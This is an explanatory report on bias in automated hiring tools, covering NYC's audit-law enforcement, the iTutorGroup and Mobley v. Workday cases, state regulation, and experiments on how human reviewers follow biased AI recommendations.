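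In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann says that the law "has no teeth" and that employers can escape it by claiming some human involvement. This is slightly overstated, because the law still applies if a person decides but gives the tool's score the most weight, though outsiders cannot check how much weight the score gets.

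Some employers also have a reason to hide a bad result, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for not publishing. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. They also said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. The published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

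### Enforcement through 2026

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could find employers that had ignored the law entirely.

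DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test it, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline might not get many complaints, because DCWP asks people for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer never disclosed it.

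DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

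The city's requirements appeared unchanged in August 2026, when DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed no new or amended rule. A City Council bill from May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. DCWP has gained staff, a larger budget and a data analysis division since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner early in the year. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

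## What lawsuits have alleged and shown

A lawsuit can force companies to hand over records that no outside auditor sees, but this may take years. The main US case against a screening vendor, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. An earlier case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup ended much faster, mainly because the alleged bias was a simple rule.

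### An explicit age limit

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. By the agency's count, the software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them applied again with the same details and a later date of birth, and got an interview offer. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the allegation.

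Rejecting people above a certain age takes one line of ordinary code, though lawyers often call this the first settlement over AI hiring bias. The case was easy to prove because anyone who read the code could find the rule, if it existed, and two applications were enough to expose it, as they were when Collier tested the admissions program at St George's. The claim was disparate treatment, so the EEOC didn't need statistics on other applicants.

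A learned score is much harder to challenge this way. Changing a graduation year might lower an applicant's score only slightly, and the applicant never sees it. A recruiter may also make the final decision. A plaintiff therefore needs records on many applicants to show bias.

### Mobley's complaint against a vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He filed a complaint with the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday three months later, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

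Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied to more than 100 employers' postings on Workday's platform without getting a job. He says one application was for a role at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched those of the contract job he already held there. He says he submitted another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Workday sells the software but doesn't employ the people who apply through it, and federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked supporting facts and let Mobley rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The EEOC then filed a brief on Mobley's side.

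The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the main claims to go ahead. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a vendor can be liable as a company's agent if the company hands it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, a spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

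At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation.

Workday argued that the word "agent" serves only to make employers responsible for their agents' actions. It relied on an appeals court decision that individual supervisors can't be sued as agents. Lin found that Workday had raised the argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. She reasoned that employers control their supervisors closely and have a strong incentive to correct them, but Mobley had not alleged that employers have such control over Workday's algorithms.

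At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin therefore ruled that Workday could be an agent if its customers delegate rejections to its software, and Mobley still has to prove that they do. Workday says its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because a vendor can know that its tool harms a group without intending the harm. Mobley can ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges. Lin also rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs without Workday's help.

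### How much 100 rejections show

Lin found that Mobley's record of rejections made a disparity plausible. The hour-long turnaround and the other late-night rejections suggested automation, and the complaint's references to Amazon's abandoned tool helped make causation plausible. None of this is strong evidence about Workday's software. A fast rejection could come from a yes-or-no question about a work permit, and Amazon's tool was a different product.

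The number of rejections is also hard to interpret without a comparison. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made over 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had this chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who submitted 100 applications would get no offer.

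But the average includes jobs that are easy to get. If one application in 50 leads to an offer, about 13% of people would get no offers from 100 applications. People with long runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue. A court needs to know how similar applicants from other groups fared.

### The collective action on age

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The proposed collective was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Unlike members of most class actions, they must opt in.

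Lin ruled that one question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, was common to all potential members, but did not find that Workday had discriminated against anyone. The standard at this stage is lenient, and meeting it only means that potential members get a notice about the case.

Workday replied that it doesn't recommend applicants, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to the company's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also maintained that its AI can't reject anyone unless the employer participates in some way. Lin wrote that even if that was true, a tool can contribute to a decision without making it alone.

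In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product line Workday bought the year before. More than 15,000 people have since joined, but the potential number is far larger. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites court filings that put rejections through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. That figure doesn't show how many of the applications an AI feature scored, since employers can switch the features off.

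The age claim has a legal weakness that the race claim doesn't. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Those rulings don't bind Lin, who reads the law as covering applicants too. Law360 reported in July 2026 that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claim could fail even if the plaintiffs prove that the software disadvantages older applicants.

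### Which claims survive

Three more named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, have joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination and under California law. They amended their complaint after Lin found parts of it deficient in March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reported that in the new version they described Workday's tools as controlled from its California headquarters.

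That was enough for the California claims to survive when Lin ruled again on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under state law for its own conduct in California, even toward applicants who live elsewhere. Hughes can also pursue a claim that hiring algorithms use medical leave and similar gaps in employment as proxies for illness.

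| Claim or theory | Status after the June 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Race discrimination against Black applicants, federal law | Continues |
| Sex discrimination, federal law | Continues |
| Age discrimination, federal law | Continues, but Workday has since asked Lin to break up the collective |
| Disability discrimination, federal law | Continues, including Hughes's claim about proxies |
| Race, sex and age discrimination, California law | Continues |
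| Race discrimination against Asian American applicants | Dismissed because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024, but could return with new evidence |
| Workday as an employment agency | Dismissed in 2024 |
| Workday as an employer using the tools for its own hiring | Struck out because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |

Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This is a better answer to an accusation of deliberate age screening, like the one against iTutorGroup, than to a disparate-impact claim. Software with no field for age can still read a graduation year, such as the 1995 on Mobley's resume,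 which suggests an applicant's age.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings.

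Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. They concern whether applicants can sue together, not whether the software is biased. The answer matters because few rejected applicants could afford to analyze a vendor's algorithm on their own.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

The plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice caused a significant disparity. In federal age cases, a defendant can then defend the practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity.

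Causation may be the hardest part, because a recruiter's decision usually comes between the score and the rejection. One way to test it would be to compare similar jobs with a feature switched on and off. In this invented example, older applicants do worse either way:

| AI feature | Under 40, advanced | 40 or over, advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |
| On | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

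The feature can't have caused the gap that exists when it is off. If the jobs and applicants are otherwise alike, the wider gap when it is on would be evidence that the feature adds to the disparity. If the ratio were 0.80 in both rows, the plaintiffs would have shown a disparity but not that the feature caused it.

Workday makes a rough version of this argument. The people who joined the age claim report that 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature rejected them or never replied, as did nearly 500 employers that had not. This weakens the inference from rejections alone. But the declarations come mostly from people who were turned down. To determine whether the feature changed the rate of rejection, an expert would need records on everyone who applied, including those who succeeded.

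The expert would also have to compare applicants for the same job, because pooling data across jobs can mislead, as it can in New York's audits.

### What discovery can and can't reach

Applicants usually don't know whether software scored them, what their score was, or who else applied. Reuters reported that experts cite this lack of information and the complexity of the technology as reasons so few have sued.

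Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other, could produce records that link an applicant's score to the employer's settings, the time a recruiter opened the file and the eventual decision. Researchers who run name-swap experiments have none of these records, and New York's audits don't require most of them. Internal messages could also show what a vendor knew about a disparity and whether it had rejected a fairer alternative.

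The results in *Mobley* have been mixed. Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three rulings that a magistrate judge made on May 29, 2026:

- Workday can withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers selected the data and the purpose of the tests was legal advice.
- Workday doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain that data on demand.
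- Workday must produce the workforce reports it prepared for the federal government, since it uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

The second ruling leaves the plaintiffs to seek records from individual employers, and some of those employers have told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve the problem together.

The first ruling lets Workday tell the public that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups while keeping the results from the people suing it. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside court didn't waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Duane Morris, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep the results privileged. Companies may test more candidly if the results can't be used against them, but applicants then learn less about what the tests found.

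Workday says the data from discovery contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyze the age claim. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. These are Workday's descriptions of its opponents' evidence, and Lin has not ruled on them. If they are accurate, the plaintiffs still lack the most important evidence for the age claim more than three years after Mobley sued. If the records include graduation years, those could be used to estimate ages, though less precisely.

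### Sirius XM and Eightfold

In August 2025 Arshon Harper, a Black applicant for technology jobs, sued an employer, the satellite radio company Sirius XM, instead of a software vendor. Harper reports applying for about 150 positions there and alleges that the company used iCIMS screening software that relied on proxies for race, such as schools and zip codes. Suing one employer avoids the dispute over whether a vendor is an employer's agent, and that employer should have the applicant records. A plaintiff still has to show that the software caused the rejections.

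In January 2026, two job seekers filed a case in California against Eightfold, the vendor that published the comparison between its Match Score and chat models. They argue that Eightfold's reports on applicants are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should be able to see them and dispute errors. The case does not allege discrimination. Eightfold has said that it uses data from candidates and its customers and does not scrape social media. If the argument succeeds, applicants could get some of the information they need for a discrimination claim without having to prove bias first.

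### Federal retreat and state rules

The federal government has largely stopped helping with disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the planned withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines continue this policy. The EEOC could still sue over an explicit age rule, like the one it alleged iTutorGroup used, but it probably would not support Mobley now, as it did in 2024.

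Applicants can still sue on their own after going through the EEOC, but they lose the benefit of an agency investigation, in which the EEOC can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. For people who can't tell whether a tool scored them, losing that investigation may matter more than losing a supportive brief.

State law has become more important as a result. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make bias testing relevant to a claim or defense. A company that relies on its tests in court would probably have to disclose results it could otherwise keep privileged. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as proxies for protected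 groups.

Connecticut's SB 5, effective October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because Lin had already written in 2024 that employers can't escape federal liability by delegating hiring to someone else. Applicants in Connecticut still have to prove discrimination.

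## Laboratory experiments on people reviewing biased recommendations

Workday argues that its AI can't reject anyone unless the employer takes part, and New York's audit law doesn't cover a score that a recruiter weighs equally with other criteria. A recruiter's involvement protects applicants only if the recruiter notices and corrects the tool's mistakes. Researchers can rarely tell from hiring records whether that happens, because the records don't show whom the recruiter would have chosen without the tool. In an experiment, they can set how biased the recommendations are and compare the choices of people who see them with those of people who don't.

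### What the EU expects of human reviewers

*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, gives three reasons to expect human oversight to make AI fairer. A person can catch bias and errors, answer for a decision in a way software can't, and consider individual circumstances. For example, a recruiter might realize that a gap in someone's work history was parental leave.

The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimize risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into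 Force*.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves decisions and isn't a formality, and "effective" only if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. Adding a person to the process isn't enough to meet that standard. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that employers and others who use these systems should keep testing whether human control works, since poor oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

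### Deference and selective override

Human review can fail in two main ways. Reviewers may defer to the tool even when its advice is wrong or biased, or they may override it selectively, accepting advice that suits their own preferences and rejecting more of the rest. Making the tool fair solves the first problem, but selective reviewers can still reintroduce bias.

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified, and a reviewer can reject people the tool recommends but can't add anyone:

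| Tool recommends (men / women) | What the reviewer does | Advanced (men / women) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | Accepts everyone | 60 / 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 / 50 | Rejects 20% of each group | 40 / 40 | 1.0 |
| 50 / 50 | Rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women | 45 / 35 | 0.78 |
| 60 / 40 | Rejects 10% of the men and 30% of the women | 54 / 28 | 0.52 |

In the second and third rows, the reviewer rejects 20 of the 100 people the tool recommended, so an employer that records only how often reviewers override the tool couldn't tell the fair reviewer from the biased one.

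### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of deference. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and had usable data from 528. Each participant reviewed candidates for four jobs, with four minutes per job to read five resumes and pick three people to interview.

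Two of the five candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth had a resume written for a different occupation. Names and memberships in student and ethnic organizations signaled each candidate's race. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

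Participants saw no recommendations for the first job. For the other three, they saw simulated recommendations in random order: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one other candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on the shortlists of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier, so that its level would be realistic. They also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction.

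A participant who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the advice favored White candidates and the estimated probability that participants favored them.

| Recommendations | Advice, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | Advice, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
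| None | – | 0.49 | – | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Moderately pro-White | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Moderately anti-White | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Severely pro-White | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Severely anti-White | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With severely biased advice, they favored whichever group the tool favored.

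Participants who favored White candidates still picked one of the other two, so the 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the candidates they picked were White. On average, participants in that condition picked 1.9 of the two White candidates and 1.1 of the other two. Those are selection rates of 95% and 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. The design kept the ratio from falling below 0.5, so a real reviewer with more freedom could produce a larger gap.

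The AI's advice had a large effect on participants' choices. Wilson and colleagues conclude that people copy an AI's bias almost exactly, because under moderate bias the choices didn't differ significantly from the advice. The results also roughly fit a model in which participants followed the advice about four times in five and otherwise chose at random. For high-status jobs under moderate bias, that model gives 0.69 and 0.31, and the observed values were 0.75 and 0.25.

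### What following the advice cost

Participants had little reason to resist the recommendations, because the four main candidates were about equally good and following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Someone who can't tell which of two candidates is better may reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie, especially with less than a minute per resume. The tool also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would follow it into an obvious mistake.

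Many applicants near a cutoff are hard to tell apart, so reviewers who use a biased tool to break every tie will still repeatedly disadvantage one group. Participants who saw only a few recommendations also had little chance of noticing a pattern in them.

Distrust of the tool only partly protected participants from its bias. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, severely anti-White advice still lowered the probability of favoring White candidates for high-status jobs by 44.6%. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. They may have recognized the stereotypical bias more easily. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after making their choices.

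The study also used only men's names for its main candidates. As far as anyone knows, most participants weren't professional recruiters. 39.2% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people, but Wilson and colleagues didn't count recruiters separately. Hiring experience didn't help to predict participants' choices, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result may not apply to people who recruit every day.

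The analysis also leaves out a third of the 2,300 trials. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of them. In another 429, an error made the neutral or moderately biased advice recommend the groups at the wrong rates. The error didn't affect the severe conditions, which produced the largest effects. Dropping the 345 trials could bias the results in either direction. For example, a participant who picked the recommended White candidates and the unqualified one had followed the advice completely, but that trial is excluded.

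### When the advice is wrong

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which a total of 1,403 students and HR employees each judged 16 resumes for a quality management job at a car company. Each decision had a right answer, and exactly half of the applicants met the listed criteria. Some participants saw advice, supposedly from a prescreening, that was correct for three-quarters of the resumes.

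HR employees working without advice judged 68% of the resumes correctly. With correct advice they got 71% right, and with incorrect advice 56%. Across the five experiments, correct advice raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 9 to 12. The advice would have had to be right about 79% of the time to avoid lowering the HR employees' overall accuracy. Whether participants believed the advice came from an AI or a colleague made little difference.

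These participants deferred less than the previous experiment might suggest, since they still reached the right answer more than half the time when the advice was wrong. In an extreme case where a tool approved every qualified man and wrongly rejected every qualified woman, reviewers as accurate as the HR employees would advance about 71% of the men and 56% of the women. The impact ratio would be 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold but far above the zero that would result if the employer followed the tool automatically.

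The wrong advice in these experiments wasn't biased against any group, so the calculation assumes that reviewers would treat biased errors like random ones. They might do better if they noticed that the tool kept rejecting women, or worse if they shared the prejudice.

### Rankings and attention

A reviewer can also defer to a ranking by not reading the applications near the bottom. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) gave participants a clickable dashboard with an AI's ranking of job applicants and asked them to adjust the order. Participants paid more attention to the applicants the AI had ranked higher.

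Reviewers who spread their attention more evenly also searched more and made better selections. Those who hardly searched did poorly. This doesn't prove that making someone read every file would improve their choices, because conscientious reviewers may both read more and judge better. Starting at the top makes sense if the ranking is good, but a reviewer who never opens a low-ranked file can't discover that the ranking is wrong.

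### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared a fair AI with a discriminatory one in an experiment with 1,411 reviewers who worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a lending game. These people became the "applicants", so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The professionals then made 12 choices between two applicants. Those from HR earned more if an applicant they hired had solved more sums, and those from banking earned more if a borrower had repaid more. The professionals could therefore lose money by choosing badly, unlike the participants choosing among equally qualified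 candidates.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from an AI trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

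Participants followed both AIs equally, but not very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They also gave both AIs similar ratings for fairness. Access to an AI didn't improve their results:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
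| Sums if the participant had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrower | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points if the participant had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The second and fourth rows probably flatter the AIs, which had learned from the same 528 people they were grading.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report, measures how biased participants were when they decided alone. They slightly preferred women, who had a 54% chance of being chosen over otherwise similar men. Germans had a small, statistically insignificant advantage over Italians overall, but participants favored applicants from their own country. Together, these two estimates imply that German participants chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, and Italian participants did so about 51%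 of the time.

The fair AI removed the preference for women, so the "gender bias" it reduced was a bias against men. It didn't change German participants' bias against Italians. The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender is less clear, because the 2024 paper describes a switch from favoring women to favoring men, while one passage in the full report describes only a reduced preference for women, with a reversal among male participants. Gaudeul and colleagues chart these effects but don't give their exact size.

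### Did the professionals override selectively?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favor the kinds of applicant they preferred. Participants had stated their preferences before making any choices, and those preferences helped predict whom they chose. But the preferences had about as much influence without an AI as with one. The fair AI therefore neither helped people discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared, nor stopped them from acting on their preferences.

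The evidence is mixed on whether people followed the generic AI more when they agreed with it. The AI shifted male participants' choices toward men more than it shifted female participants' choices. For nationality, one passage in the full report describes a stronger effect on Germans, whose preference matched the AI's recommendations, but another describes a stronger effect on Italians.

The low rate of agreement with the AIs may also reflect inattention. Among participants who decided alone, the applicants' characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in choices. HR participants hired people who had solved slightly fewer sums than the average applicant, who solved 61. Participants who were guessing would have ignored both good and bad advice, which would look like independent judgment.

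The results of the experiments on equally qualified candidates and on these professionals can both be right. In the first, participants had long resumes to read, little time and no obvious reason to prefer any candidate, so a recommendation could decide their choice. In the second, they saw six facts about each applicant and could apply their own ideas about age or education. Professional experience might also explain part of the difference, but the experiments differed in too many ways to isolate its effect.

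### Balanced lists

Another approach is to change who appears on the list instead of recommending particular people. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), over 4,900 participants saw eight invented candidates for one of 14 professions and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned men's or women's names and pronouns to the profiles and varied the share of women on the list between a quarter, half and three-quarters.

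If gender makes no difference, the chance that k of the four people chosen from a balanced list are women is

P(k) = C(4, k) × C(4, 4 − k) / C(8, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Out of 100 participants, about 51 should choose two women, 23 should choose three, and only one or two should choose four.

Participants choosing from a gender-balanced list showed no significant gender preference for ten professions, including plumbers and software engineers, but they did for the other four. Women made up 60% of the top-four choices for obstetrician-gynecologists and 58% for nannies, but only 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. Sixteen of 100 participants chose four women as obstetrician-gynecologists. Most of the preference for female obstetrician-gynecologists and nannies came from female participants, and changing the share of women on the list didn't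 remove it.

A balanced list lets a reviewer without a strong preference choose evenly, but it doesn't change an existing preference. It may also be impossible to produce. Women were only 3.5% of plumbers, so an employer couldn't normally fill half a shortlist with them. LinkedIn's re-ranking avoids this problem by matching women's share of the available candidates, so it can't show what would happen with equal numbers of men and women.

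Peng and colleagues report that bias disappeared when they looked only at each participant's first choice, and suggest that people judge the best candidate more objectively. But for obstetrician-gynecologists, women were 59% of first choices. The difference was no longer statistically significant mainly because each participant supplied one choice instead of four. Participants were also recommending someone to a friend, so a preference for a female gynecologist may reflect what they thought the friend would want as a patient, which is different from whom a hospital should hire.

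### How a model's bias reaches the reviewer

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) later tested whether a more biased model makes its users more biased. Participants read eight real biographies, for example of four surgeons and four physicians, and tried to pick the four surgeons. Half of the surgeons and half of the physicians were women. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simple word-counting model, a neural network or a model that chose at random. The screen looked the same for all three models.

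Both trained models improved people's accuracy. Participants correctly identified 61% of the surgeons when working alone, 74% with the word-counting model and 68% with the neural network. They would have done better by accepting all the advice, since the models alone identified 82% and 89%, respectively.

The table shows the gap between women and men in how often each was correctly identified, in percentage points. A positive number favors women, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

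| Who chose | Paralegals | Surgeons | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Word-counting model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| People with the word-counting model | +15* | −16* | +7 |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
| People with the neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13* | +3 |

For surgeons, people using the word-counting model had the same 16-point gap as the model. People using the neural network had no significant gap in any of the six occupations tested, even though the network itself had significant gaps. Peng and colleagues conclude that some models reduce human bias and others increase it.

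The table supports this only in part. People who received random advice, which doesn't systematically favor men, had a 13-point gap for surgeons, more than twice the gap among people working alone. Each figure is based on roughly 400 women and 400 men, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so many of the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

The finding on errors is stronger. When the word-counting model was wrong, participants agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. They agreed with the neural network's errors 50% to 66% of the time, about as often as with random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model relying on individual words was easier for people to understand. Alternatively, the same words may have misled both the model and the participants, who would then have made some of the same errors without any advice. People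 working alone agreed equally often with both models overall, but that doesn't show how often they agreed with each model's errors.

### What explanations, warnings and training changed

Explaining an AI's advice could lead people to follow more of its mistakes if they trust advice they can understand. In their experiments on wrong advice, Cecil and colleagues explained the advice by highlighting the words in a resume that most influenced the AI's recommendation, or by using bar charts to show how well the applicant met each criterion. Participants' overall accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with unexplained advice, and they were no better at rejecting the wrong recommendations.

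The professionals in Italy and Germany saw unusually plain explanations. The generic AI's screen could show "+ +" next to "Male" and "− −" next to "Female". Together with the warning about discrimination, this should have made the bias hard to miss, but participants still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. A bias hidden in an ordinary score would be harder to detect.

In the ranking experiment, Malin and colleagues stressed to some participants that they were responsible for their decisions and explained the AI's possible shortcomings to others. Neither message changed the relationship between how evenly people searched and how well they chose. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 hiring experiment, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. People may respond less to a general warning than to noticing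 that the tool keeps favoring one group.

Wilson and colleagues also studied the effect of taking an implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, as a sign of unconscious associations, here between race and social status. Some participants took it before reviewing resumes and others took it afterward. For high-status jobs, those who took it first favored Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs fell by a similar amount.

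The evidence for this effect is weak. Task order significantly affected how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs, but no direct comparison between the two orders was significant. The order also didn't significantly change how strongly people responded to the recommendations. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes in general without making them better at resisting a biased tool. Their scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

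In follow-up interviews, 13 of the Italian and German professionals described other obstacles. They generally saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of the results, but the experiment didn't test any of these measures. Feedback would be difficult to provide in real hiring because employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

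## Human review in real recruiting

Participants in the laboratory experiments could usually see every candidate, including those the tool didn't recommend. Recruiters often see only the shortlist, so they can't reconsider candidates the tool left off it.

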